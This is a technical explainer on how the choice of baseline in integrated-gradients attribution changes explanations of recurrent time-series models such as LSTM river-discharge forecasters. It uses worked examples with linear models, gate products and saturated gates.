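# Baseline choice in integrated gradients for recurrent time-series models: how it changes attributions and how to report them

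## Integrated gradients, recurrent models and the reference input

Integrated gradients (IG) explains a neural network's output by comparing it with the output for a reference input, called the baseline. The method divides the difference between the two outputs among the individual input values. Each value's share is its attribution, a signed number. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced IG and tried it on image, text and chemistry models. For time series, no baseline is generally accepted, and the attributions depend on which one the analyst picks.

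In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) trained small recurrent networks to predict a river's discharge on a given day from 365 days of five weather variables, or 1,825 inputs: precipitation, solar radiation, minimum and maximum temperature, and vapour pressure. They trained one model for a basin where 56% of the precipitation falls at temperatures below freezing, and another for a basin without snow. To estimate how many past days each prediction depended on, they computed IG, summed the five attributions for each day, and looked for the first day in the window at which this daily sum jumped by more than a small threshold. In the snowy basin, predictions depended on fewer than about 20 days in summer and on 140 to 150 days in the melting season, which reaches back to the start of winter. In the snow-free basin, they depended on 10 to 15 days in the dry season, and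 the median peaked at about 120 days.

These figures agree with what hydrologists know about snow and soil storage. They also depend on the baseline, a sequence of zeros that the chapter mentions in one sentence, because every attribution in the analysis is measured relative to it.

In *AIFL*, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) describe a current global streamflow model of this type from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which takes five daily weather variables over 180 days. They found that a 365-day window brought negligible gains in accuracy, though *Joint distribution of upstream runoff governs downstream river-discharge prediction uncertainty* (2026) uses the full year. IG addresses only which days a particular forecast relies on, not how much history improves accuracy on average.

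### How a recurrent model processes a window

The window is a matrix x with one row for each of the T time steps and one column for each of the D channels, or measured variables. The entry $x_{t,d}$ is the value of channel d at time t. In the river case, T = 365 and D = 5.

A feedforward network would receive all the entries at once. A recurrent model takes the rows in order and carries a vector forward, the hidden state, in which it stores what it has read so far. In the notation of Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, the update is

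$$h_t = \phi(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0,$$

where $x_t$ is the current row, $h_{t-1}$ the previous hidden state and φ a nonlinear function with the same weights at every step. An output layer then turns the last hidden state into the prediction. In the river model this layer is a weighted sum of the ten numbers in $h_{365}$ plus a constant, so a snowfall in January can affect the discharge in May only through the state that the network has carried across all the days in between.

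The simplest recurrent networks recompute the whole hidden state at each step and lose old information quickly. *Rainfall–runoff modelling using Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) networks* (Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which such networks could hardly retain information for more than ten steps, far too few to model snow or groundwater. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second vector, called the cell state, and three gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current row and the previous hidden state. The forget gate multiplies the old cell state, the input gate multiplies the candidate new content, and the sum of the two products is the new cell state. The output gate sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state.

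The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell state. Its update gate $z_t$ mixes the previous state directly with a candidate state $\tilde{h}_t$, giving $h_t = (1 - z_t)h_{t-1} + z_t\tilde{h}_t$. Its reset gate sets how much of the previous state enters the candidate. In both designs the gates depend on the input, so a different value on one day can change how much the network retains from other days.

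### The formula

Let F be the model output under study, a single number, and let x′ be a baseline of the same shape as the window. The attribution of channel d at time t is

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(x) = (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\, d\alpha .$$

In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) write the formula in this form for time-series classifiers and say that the baseline in such applications is typically 0.

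The factor in front is the difference between the actual value and its baseline value. As α goes from 0 to 1, the whole window, all T × D entries together, moves along a straight path from x′ to x. The partial derivative is the slope of the output with respect to the one entry $x_{t,d}$ at a point on the path, and the integral averages that slope over the path. If F is a discharge in millimetres per day and the channel is a temperature, the slope is in millimetres per day per degree, and the attribution is in millimetres per day. An entry that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of exactly zero, even if the model relies on it heavily.

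The gradient at the input takes less computation than an average over a path, but it can miss a feature's effect. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0), which rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and is flat from there on. At the input x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient alone would attribute nothing to x, although f has risen from 0 to 1 since x = 0. With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2 and the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1.

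The same function also shows how much the attribution depends on the baseline. With a baseline of −1 the attribution is 3 × 2/3 = 2, and with a baseline of 1 it is 0. The model, the input and the output are the same in all three cases.

### Completeness

The attributions of a window add up to F(x) − F(x′). This property, completeness, follows from the chain rule in a few lines. Write the output along the path as a function of α alone, g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)). Each entry of the window changes at the constant rate $x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}$ as α grows, so

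$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{t,d} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,(x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) on the left, which is F(x) − F(x′). On the right, each term of the sum becomes the attribution of one entry. The argument requires F to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which is true of standard LSTMs and GRUs because they consist of smooth functions.

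The derivation does not restrict x′. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article on image classifiers, points out that completeness holds for any baseline. In the one-variable example, the attributions 2, 1 and 0 each match the output difference for their own baseline, so an analyst cannot use completeness to choose a baseline.

### The finite sum and its check

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m points on the path:

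$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(x) \approx (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d})\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}} .$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. For an LSTM translation system, which they describe as highly nonlinear, they needed 100 to 1,000 steps. The river study used 1,000 steps.

Completeness provides a test of whether m is large enough. The computed attributions should sum to F(x) − F(x′), and a large gap between the two means m should be increased. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, five steps give an attribution of 0.8 and a gap of 0.2, while 51 steps reduce the gap to about 0.02. Deciding which gaps are large takes judgement. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests comparing the gap with the size of the output, but comparing it with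 the output difference seems safer, since a gap of 0.01 is trivial relative to an output of 2 but serious if the two outputs differ by only 0.02.

The gap measures only numerical error. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the error in estimating the path integral with a finite sum. It can be nearly zero whether the baseline is average weather, a year-long drought or physically impossible temperatures, so a small gap is not evidence that the baseline was appropriate.

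A small gap between the summed attributions and the output difference is also weaker evidence about single attributions than it looks, because errors of opposite sign cancel in the sum. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) addresses this for a related quantity, the contributions of pathways inside an image network, by comparing each contribution with its value at 512 steps. The total gap was under 1% of the output difference from the outset, but the paper also checks the ranking of the largest contributions separately. At 64 steps, that ranking overlapped with the 512-step ranking by more than 0.9 for the vast majority of images. The equivalent precaution for a recurrent model is to double the number of steps, m, and check whether the individual attributions change.

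Changing the baseline may also require changing the number of steps, m. According to the error bound in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024), the error grows with how fast the gradient changes along the path and shrinks as the steps get smaller, falling roughly as 1/m for equal steps. A different baseline gives a different path, which may cross a region where the model is much steeper, so a value of m that was large enough for the first baseline can be too small for the second.

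### Which output

F must be a single number, and the analyst has to choose it before computing attributions. In the river study, F was the discharge on the last day of the window. The model of Taccari and colleagues produces ten daily forecasts at once, so the analyst must also choose which day to use. F can also be a value inside the model rather than a forecast. Kratzert and colleagues ran IG a second time to get attributions for a single memory cell whose value tracked the amount of snow in the basin.

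For forecasts, the remaining issue is units. If the model predicts discharge in standard deviations from its mean, the attributions are also in standard deviations, and multiplying them by the standard deviation of discharge converts them to millimetres per day. The mean cancels in the difference F(x) − F(x′).

Classifiers are harder because attributions can be computed for either the logit, which is the raw score for a class, or the probability the model derives from the logits. Suppose a two-class model has a logit of 0 at the baseline and 4 at the input. The logit attributions then add up to 4, while the probability attributions add up to 0.98 − 0.50 = 0.48. The order of the attributions can also differ, because the probability hardly changes where the logit is extreme, so gradients from that part of the path contribute little to the probability attributions.

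Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that in a model with several classes, adding the same input-dependent term to every logit changes the logits' gradients but leaves every probability the same. Two models with identical predictions can thus have different logit attributions, which is why Lerma and Lucas prefer probabilities for IG. However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods that integrate gradients did better on logits in tests on image models.

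Neither result resolves the question for recurrent models, but an analyst can hold the output constant while comparing baselines. *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* (2021), a study of text classifiers, treats the combinations of two outputs, two baselines and two step counts as eight separate configurations of IG, which seems the right way to keep track of them.

### The original advice, and why sensors resist it

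Sundararajan and colleagues make two recommendations about the baseline. The first is that its score should be near zero, F(x′) ≈ 0. The attributions then add up to approximately F(x), so a reader can take them as a division of the prediction without thinking about the baseline. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) gives the same advice for text models.

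A near-zero score is not enough. Someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but using this picture as a baseline would add artefacts to the attributions. The second recommendation is therefore that the baseline should convey a complete absence of signal. For object recognition they propose a black image, which is a valid input and which people also regard as empty. For text they propose a zero embedding (an embedding is the vector that represents a word in the model). No word has that vector, but training tends to give less important words shorter vectors, so a vector of length zero represents a complete lack of importance. In their one recurrent example, the LSTM translator, they set the embeddings of all tokens to zero except the start and end markers.

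This advice is dated even for text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that models that predict text one token at a time have never learned to treat a zero embedding as missing information. The model in that paper learned to fill in masked tokens, so its mask embedding does represent missing information, and the paper uses it as the baseline.

A river model trained on complete weather records has no such learned value, and the physical scales do not supply one. Zero degrees Celsius is around the temperature at which precipitation turns to snow. Zero precipitation means a dry day, and 365 consecutive days of it would be a drought. A price of zero means the asset is worthless. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a patient's blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal but would get an attribution of zero with a zero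 baseline.

The near-zero score is also hard to apply to time-series models. Sundararajan and colleagues defined F as a function with values between 0 and 1, where zero has a plain meaning. A predicted discharge of zero means a dry river if the unit is millimetres per day, but average flow if it is standard deviations from the mean. In a two-class model, a logit of zero means a probability of one half.

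Analysts of time series mostly use one of three baselines. A zero baseline sets every entry of x′ to 0 on the scale that the model receives. A mean baseline sets every entry of a channel to that channel's average, usually over the training data. A moving-average baseline replaces each value with the average of its neighbours in time, trailing if it uses only past values and centred if it uses values on both sides. The first two can coincide. Kratzert and colleagues normalised their inputs by the mean and standard deviation of the training period, so their sequence of zeros presumably represented a year in which every day had the same average weather.

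## What question a baseline asks

When people blame an outcome on a cause, they at least implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause. Sundararajan and colleagues use this habit to motivate the baseline, x′, which represents the situation without the cause. An attribution is therefore part of an answer to "why this output rather than the output at x′?", so the question depends on which baseline the analyst chooses.

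### The linear model

This dependence does not come from the complexity of neural networks. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, demonstrate it with the linear model $F(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$. The obvious way to divide a prediction is to give input i the product $w_i x_i$, since these products add up to the prediction. But the slope with respect to input i is $w_i$ everywhere, so IG gives

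$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i),$$

which equals $w_i x_i$ only if $x'_i = 0$. The obvious answer silently assumes a zero baseline. With the average input as the baseline, the attributions show instead which departures from average conditions mattered.

Suppose a model predicts discharge as 0.2 times the rain in millimetres plus 0.1 times the temperature in degrees Celsius. On a day with 10 mm of rain and 4 °C, it predicts 2.4. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients attributes 2.0 to rain and 0.4 to temperature. If the baseline is average weather, say 3 mm and 9 °C, it attributes 1.4 to rain and −0.5 to temperature. Temperature's attribution changes sign because 4 °C is above zero but below average.

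### What changes with the baseline

A new baseline changes the total that IG divides among the inputs, the difference between each input and its reference, and the path over which IG averages the gradients. In the linear example, the total fell from 2.4 to 0.9 and the temperature difference went from 4 to −5. The new path had no effect because the gradients are constant.

In a nonlinear model, the path from baseline to input can change a feature's attribution even when the baseline output and that feature's own baseline value stay the same. For example, $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ equals 6 at the input (2, 3). The slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, so its average along a straight path is halfway between the baseline and input values of $x_2$. With the baseline (0, 0), this average is 1.5, so $x_1$ gets 2 × 1.5 = 3 and $x_2$ gets the other 3. With the baseline (0, 2), the baseline output is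 still 0, so the attributions still sum to 6, and $x_1$ still differs from its baseline value by 2. But the average slope is now 2.5, so $x_1$ gets 5 and $x_2$ gets 1.

One input's attribution can thus depend on the other inputs' reference values. An LSTM's gates multiply quantities in a similar way, so changing the reference value for one day can change the attributions for other days.

### Inputs that equal their reference

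An input equal to its baseline value gets zero attribution whatever the gradients are, because the difference $x_i - x'_i$ multiplies the whole integral. In the product example, the baseline (2, 0) assigns 0 to $x_1$ and all 6 to $x_2$, although doubling $x_1$ would double the output. In a river model with average weather as the baseline, temperature gets zero attribution on a day of exactly average temperature, even if that temperature determined whether the precipitation fell as snow.

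Choosing another constant moves the problem to that value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* demonstrates this with single-colour image baselines, where pixels of the baseline colour get no attribution even when they belong to the object. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024), which studies a particle physics classifier, makes the more general point that attributions miss any information the input and baseline share. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) attributes the problem to the requirement that a baseline come from the same space as the inputs. The same number can therefore be a valid measurement or a placeholder for a missing one. A rainfall of zero can mean a dry day or no information about rain, and the model cannot distinguish the two.

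With average weather as the baseline, an average temperature gets zero attribution. This is correct if the question is why the model predicted this discharge rather than the discharge in average weather, because the temperature is the same in both cases. An input that has no effect on the function gets zero for every baseline, as Sundararajan and colleagues note, so a non-zero attribution, numerical error aside, shows that the output depends on that input somewhere along the path. However, a zero obtained with a single baseline does not show that the model ignores the input.

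### One prediction against four baselines

Mamalakis and colleagues also ran an experiment on a trained network, using 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from one climate model. The simulations differ in their internal variability but share the same external influences, such as greenhouse gases. The network received a map of annual mean temperature from a single simulation, with 10,512 grid cells, and had to predict that year's global mean temperature averaged over all 80 simulations. To do this well, it had to detect the warming that the simulations share and ignore fluctuations such as El Niño.

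The feedforward network had two hidden layers, of eight and five neurons. The researchers trained it on 70 simulations and tested it on the other ten, where its mean absolute error was about 0.068 °C. The network predicted 15.4 °C from one simulation's 2022 map, and the researchers computed attributions for that prediction against four baselines.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Sum of attributions | Regions with the most credit |
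|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | about 15.4 °C | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North and South America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

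The Himalayas contribute little against a zero baseline but are among the main contributors when the baseline is 1850–1880 or 2070–2100. Their attributions have opposite signs in these two comparisons because they help explain why 2022 was warmer than the first period and cooler than the second. Many regions in the deep tropics get large attributions against the zero baseline but not against the other three.

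Mamalakis and colleagues take the zero-baseline map as evidence that the network has learned that the Earth's average temperature cannot be 0 °C, because of the heat stored in the tropics and subtropics. A simpler explanation is that the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is large in the tropics, which are more than 20 degrees above zero, and smaller in the high Himalayas, where annual means are much closer to freezing. That could account for much of the pattern in a network that behaves almost linearly, as this one seems to. The network had also never seen a map of zeros in training or testing.

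The other comparisons are more informative because the attributions do not simply follow the temperature differences. The high latitudes warmed strongly between 1850–1880 and 2022 but contribute almost nothing, and the researchers suggest that the large internal variability there may be the reason. The strong El Niño pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific on the 2025 map also contributes little, apparently because the network learned to disregard it.

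The evidence consists of attribution maps for one year of one simulation. In the published version, Mamalakis and colleagues add that a network with 12 hidden layers gave very similar results, which they do not show, and conclude that the baseline matters regardless of architecture. The formula supports that conclusion, since it applies to any differentiable F. However, two feedforward networks cannot show how large the effect is in a recurrent model.

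Mamalakis and colleagues consider the dependence on the baseline useful, because a scientist can choose the comparison that fits the problem. Other researchers want to reduce it. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of IG, warns that different baselines can give qualitatively different explanations, and reviews methods that average over many baselines to reduce the influence of any one. In the climate example, averaging the attributions for the 1850–1880 and 2070–2100 baselines would give a legitimate comparison, but one that few climate scientists would have asked for. It would offset the Himalayas' positive credit from one baseline with their negative credit from the other. The averaged attributions would sum to −0.65 °C and explain why the prediction was below 16.05 °C, the average of the two baseline outputs.

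For physiological time series, the baseline can be a state that is more obviously worth comparing against. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) uses a resting electrocardiogram as the baseline, on the grounds that rest is a neutral physiological state. The attributions then explain how the prediction differs from the prediction at rest, which they would not do if the baseline were a flat line at zero volts.

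### Methods without a visible baseline

Some attribution methods do not require the analyst to supply x′, which makes them look free of the problem. Input × Gradient multiplies each input by the slope of the output at that input, $x_i\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, explain its hidden reference with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its slopes at one point:

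$$F(x) - F(0) \approx \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The products approximately sum to the difference between the output at x and the output at zero, so zero is the baseline. The state that zero represents depends on how the analyst prepared the data. If the inputs are standardised, zero is the average state. Higgs and colleagues ran their tests on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection. In its raw coordinates, zero is an unstable equilibrium away from the states that the system visits.

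The reference is even less visible in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the neurons. Higgs and colleagues describe a separate reference for each neuron, which depends on the rule used to divide the output. Some rules shrink all of a neuron's inputs towards zero and so come close to Input × Gradient. Another shrinks only the inputs that raise the neuron's value, so the opposing inputs never enter the attribution.

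The usual reason for choosing a zero baseline is that a network's output is often close to zero when its input is. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* points out that a zero input gives an output of exactly zero if the network has no bias terms (the constants added in each layer) and its nonlinear functions pass through the origin. The paper calls the choice of zero reasonable but arbitrary. An LSTM without biases also returns zero for a window of zeros, because the candidate content is zero at every step and the cell state stays at zero. Trained LSTMs normally have biases, so the analyst has to compute F(0) rather than assume it is zero.

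Plain gradients are the exception and need no reference, because they measure how steeply the output changes at x instead of dividing a difference in output among the inputs. Higgs and colleagues compared the methods at 500 states of the Lorenz system, using a feedforward network that forecasts it. The signed values of the plain gradients were almost uncorrelated with those of Input × Gradient and LRP, with coefficients between −0.08 and 0.02.

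A hidden baseline can also make comparisons between methods misleading. If an analyst runs IG with average weather as the baseline and Input × Gradient on unstandardised data, the results may disagree only because the baselines differ. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore recommend using the same baseline for every method. In their experiment, IG and Deep SHAP agreed almost perfectly once they shared a baseline. Deep SHAP approximates the average effect of adding each input to different subsets of the other inputs.

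Two attribution methods can still disagree when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). IG attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value all along the path. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs could change attributes one half to each input.

### Whether a classifier needs only one baseline

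Mamalakis and colleagues limit their case for several baselines to regression, where they argue that the baseline determines what the prediction is compared with. In classification, they argue, the other classes already provide that comparison, so one baseline should be enough, provided that it contains no information and the model gives every class the same probability for that baseline.

However, the IG formula does not include other classes. If F is the logit of class A, the attributions sum to the change in that logit between x′ and x, regardless of how the logit of class B changes. An analyst can include B by defining F as the logit of A minus the logit of B. If the two logits are equal at the baseline, the attributions sum to the margin by which A's logit exceeds B's at x, which is close to what the argument requires.

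Requiring the baseline to give both classes equal probability fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided between the inputs. Suppose the logit for class A exceeds the logit for the other class by $x_1 - x_2$, and the input is (3, 1), so that A leads by 2. The baselines (0, 0) and (2, 2) both give each class a probability of one half, but the attributions are 3 and −1 with (0, 0) and 1 and 1 with (2, 2). The value of $x_2$ therefore counts against class A with the first baseline and for it with the second. Choosing between these baselines depends on the other condition, that the baseline contains no information.

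Some models have no neutral input until they are trained to have one. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) used a molecule with all features set to zero, but the model's prediction for it was not neutral. The researchers therefore added this empty molecule to the training data. Each batch of 99 examples had 33 real molecules, 33 empty ones labelled 1 and 33 empty ones labelled 0, which brought the prediction for the empty molecule to 0.5. This works only if the model can still be trained, and the attributions then explain the retrained model.

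Even for images, where a black picture seems empty, *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) argues that zero baselines mostly miss dark objects and that random noise is unlike anything in the training data. It suggests that there may be no baseline that both suits every input and stays close to the data. The particle-physics paper says the baseline must come from the data distribution, because a vector of zeros generally matches no physical object. But a real example from the data carries information of its own, so staying close to the data conflicts with suiting every input.

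Recent papers on sequence classifiers also use more than one baseline. *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026) uses three for the same classifier. The first is a constant zero, which represents ambient pressure. The second removes each channel's offset and keeps its fluctuations, so the input differs from the baseline only in each channel's level. The third replaces each channel with its mean, so the input differs only in its fluctuations. An analyst who wants to know whether the model relies on pressure levels or on their variation over time needs at least two of these baselines. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), on detecting depression from electrical brain recordings, uses both a zero baseline and random noise with the mean and variance of the training data. The noise removes the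 temporal structure but keeps the general size of the signal.

None of these inputs is completely uninformative. A window of zeros has no variation, but it still has a level, and ambient pressure at every sensor is a definite physical state. Noise has no meaningful order, but its amplitude may affect the classifier's output. A sequence classifier probably has no single uninformative baseline unless it was trained to treat a particular input as missing, so the analyst has to choose a comparison, just as in regression.

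## How a recurrent model spreads the effect of the baseline across time

With $F = x_1x_2$, the baseline value of one input changed the attribution of the other. In a recurrent model, the baseline value for one day can likewise change the attribution of any other day in the window.

### The gradient at one time step

A small change in the input at step t changes the hidden state at step t, which changes the state at step t + 1, and so on up to the last state and the output. By the chain rule, the slope of the output with respect to $x_t$ is the product of these successive effects:

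$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_T}\; J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}\; \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t},$$

where $J_i = \partial h_i / \partial h_{i-1}$ is a state-to-state derivative, a matrix that gives the effect of every component of one state on every component of the next. In the river model, the gradient for day 10 contains 355 of these matrices.

*Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) uses this product to analyse LSTMs. For an LSTM, $h_i$ must represent the hidden state and the cell state together.

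*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) compares this to a product of ordinary numbers, which can shrink to zero or grow without limit. If an LSTM's forget gate is 0.99 on each of 100 days, 37% of the stored content is left at the end, compared with 0.6% if the gate is 0.95.

IG evaluates this product along the path. For each α, the model processes the interpolated sequence $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ and passes through different states, so the factors in the product also differ. In a simple recurrent network with $h_i = \tanh(Wh_{i-1} + Ux_i + b)$, the factor for step i is $\mathrm{diag}(1 - h_i^2)\,W$. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) gives the general form, in which the weights are fixed but the diagonal part depends on the current input and the previous state.

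The reference value at step k therefore affects the attribution at step t even when t and k are far apart. If k comes after t, the reference value changes the factor for step k. If k comes before t, it changes the model's state when it reads $x_t$, which changes the later factors. This derived result applies to any recurrent model that is nonlinear in its inputs. In a linear recurrence with a linear output, all the factors are constants, so a reference value affects only the attribution at its own step.

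The forget-gate figures suggest how large the effect could be. If one baseline holds the gate at 0.99 for the last 100 days and another holds it at 0.95, about 60 times as much early content survives with the first at the baseline end of the path. This factor is calculated from assumed gate values, and the effect in a trained model would depend on how far its gates move.

### Three steps worked by hand

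An example model has one channel, three steps and the update $h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + x_t$, starting from $h_0 = 0$. Its output is $F = h_3^2$. Each step halves the previous state and adds the new input, so the inputs have weights c = (0.25, 0.5, 1) in the last state. For the window x = (4, 8, 6), the states are 4, 10 and 11, and the output is 121.

Let s = c·x be the last state for the input and s′ = c·x′ the last state for the baseline. The state-to-state derivatives are all 0.5 here, so only the slope of the output with respect to the last state, $2h_3$, changes along the path. Since $h_3$ moves evenly from s′ to s, this slope averages s + s′, and

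$$\mathrm{IG}_t = c_t\,(x_t - x'_t)\,(s + s').$$

The table shows the formula's results for a zero baseline, the window's mean, and a two-step trailing average. The first step has no predecessor, so its trailing average is its own value.

| Baseline x′ | s′ | Multiplier s + s′ | Attributions for steps 1, 2, 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero: (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 11 | 11, 44, 66 | 121 |
| Window mean: (6, 6, 6) | 10.5 | 21.5 | −10.75, 21.5, 0 | 10.75 |
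| Trailing average: (4, 6, 7) | 11 | 22 | 0, 22, −22 | 0 |

Step 3, whose value is 6, has the largest attribution with the zero baseline, zero attribution with the window mean, which is also 6, and a negative attribution with the trailing average, which is 7 at that step. Only step 2 has a positive attribution with all three baselines, so a claim about step 3's attribution means little without the baseline. With the trailing average, the input and the baseline happen to give the same output, so the attributions sum to zero and an analyst could not express them as percentages of the total. A moving average also separates slow variation from fast, but three steps are too few to show this.

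These comparisons change several reference values at once. Changing only the first entry of the zero baseline, from 0 to 4, isolates the effect across time. This raises s′ from 0 to 1 and the multiplier from 11 to 12, so the attributions become (0, 48, 72). The attributions for steps 2 and 3 both grow by about 9%, although their inputs and reference values are unchanged. If the output were $h_3$ instead of its square, the same change would move the attributions from (1, 4, 6) to (0, 4, 6), with no effect on the later steps.

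All of these numbers come from the formula for a constructed model. Unlike in an LSTM, the steps in this model share a single multiplier, so a new reference value at step 1 cannot change the ratio between steps 2 and 3. An LSTM's gates can change that ratio because they scale the content from different steps by different amounts.

### A gate as a product

The simplest model of a gate is the product u·v, where u is the gate's value and v is the content that it lets through. As with $x_1x_2$, each slope averages halfway between its baseline and input values, so

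$$\mathrm{IG}_u = (u - u')\,\frac{v + v'}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_v = (v - v')\,\frac{u + u'}{2}.$$

In the river model, v could be the network's record of the snow accumulated over the winter, and u could be a gate that opens on a warm day. If u = 1 and v = 10, the output is 10.

| Baseline (u′, v′) | What it represents | Credit to the gate | Credit to the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | a cold day without snow | 5 | 5 |
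| (1, 0) | a warm day without snow | 0 | 10 |
| (0, 10) | a cold day with the same snow | 10 | 0 |

The baseline output is zero in every row, so each row attributes the whole meltwater prediction. Depending on the baseline, the credit goes to the snowfall of past months, to today's warmth, or equally to both, and each attribution is correct relative to its own baseline. Only today's reference value changes between the first two rows, yet the credit for past snowfall doubles.

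A real gate is a smooth function of a weighted sum of inputs and never reaches 0 or 1. In an LSTM without biases, a window of zeros sets every gate to 0.5. With the corresponding baseline, (u′, v′) = (0.5, 0), the gate receives an attribution of 2.5 and the content receives 7.5. The analyst also cannot choose u′ and v′ independently, because a single row of weather values determines both the gates and the new content for that day.

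Other attribution methods also have to divide credit for this product between the gate and the content. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) compare several LRP rules for doing so in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*. One rule gives all the credit to the content, which matches the baseline (1, 0). They justify this rule by expanding the product around the nearest point where it is zero, where the gate keeps its actual value. Another rule gives half to each, which matches (0, 0). A third divides the credit in proportion to the weighted sums that enter the gate and the content.

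They tested these rules on a bidirectional LSTM applied to film reviews, by removing up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences in order of relevance. The rule that favours the content did about as well as measuring each word's effect by setting its embedding to zero. The equal and proportional rules were almost no better than random. This experiment concerns LRP on text, and does not show that a sensor model needs a baseline that holds its gates open. Such a baseline often does not exist, because the same inputs set both the gates and the content.

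*On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) also leaves the gates at their actual values, so the analyst doesn't choose a reference for them. The method multiplies the new content at each step by the fraction that every later gate retains. This decomposition is exact for a GRU and approximate for an LSTM. If a warm day opens a gate for old snow, the method attributes the effect to the snow.

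Input × Gradient counts the product twice. At (1, 10), it attributes 10 to the gate and 10 to the content, a total of 20 for an output of 10. *MambaLRP* (2024) derives this doubling for Mamba, a more recent sequence model with multiplicative gates, and corrects it by treating half of the gate's output as a constant. In the example, the correction attributes 5 to each, the same as IG with the baseline (0, 0).

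### Saturated gates

A gate is saturated when it is so close to 0 or 1 that its inputs hardly affect it. If its value is g, its slope is g(1 − g), which is 0.25 at g = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at g = 0.99. Ismail and colleagues write out the LSTM derivative, in which each gate contributes a term with this slope. When the forget gate is near 1, the old content passes through almost unchanged, but the inputs that keep the gate open get hardly any attribution for doing so.

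IG can recover that credit if the gate opens somewhere along the path. If the baseline closes the gate, the path crosses the steep region and the inputs that open the gate receive some of the credit. If the gate stays at 0.99 along the whole path from baseline to input, those inputs receive almost none. The baseline therefore determines whether a saturated gate appears in the explanation. These conclusions are also derived.

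In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of several LSTMs by hand, so that their workings were known, and applied IG with a zero baseline to strings of symbols. One network counted letters to detect certain ordered pairs, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. Hao built versions of this network with different degrees of saturation. Three versions differed by less than 0.001 in the amount they added per letter and gave the same output to three decimals for "accb", but their IG maps were visibly different.

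The likely reason is that the three networks agree on whole letters but not on the fractions of letters that make up the path from zero. A more saturated network reaches its maximum at a smaller fraction. Two trained sensor models could differ in the same way if they agree on all realistic windows but not on the windows between the baseline and the input.

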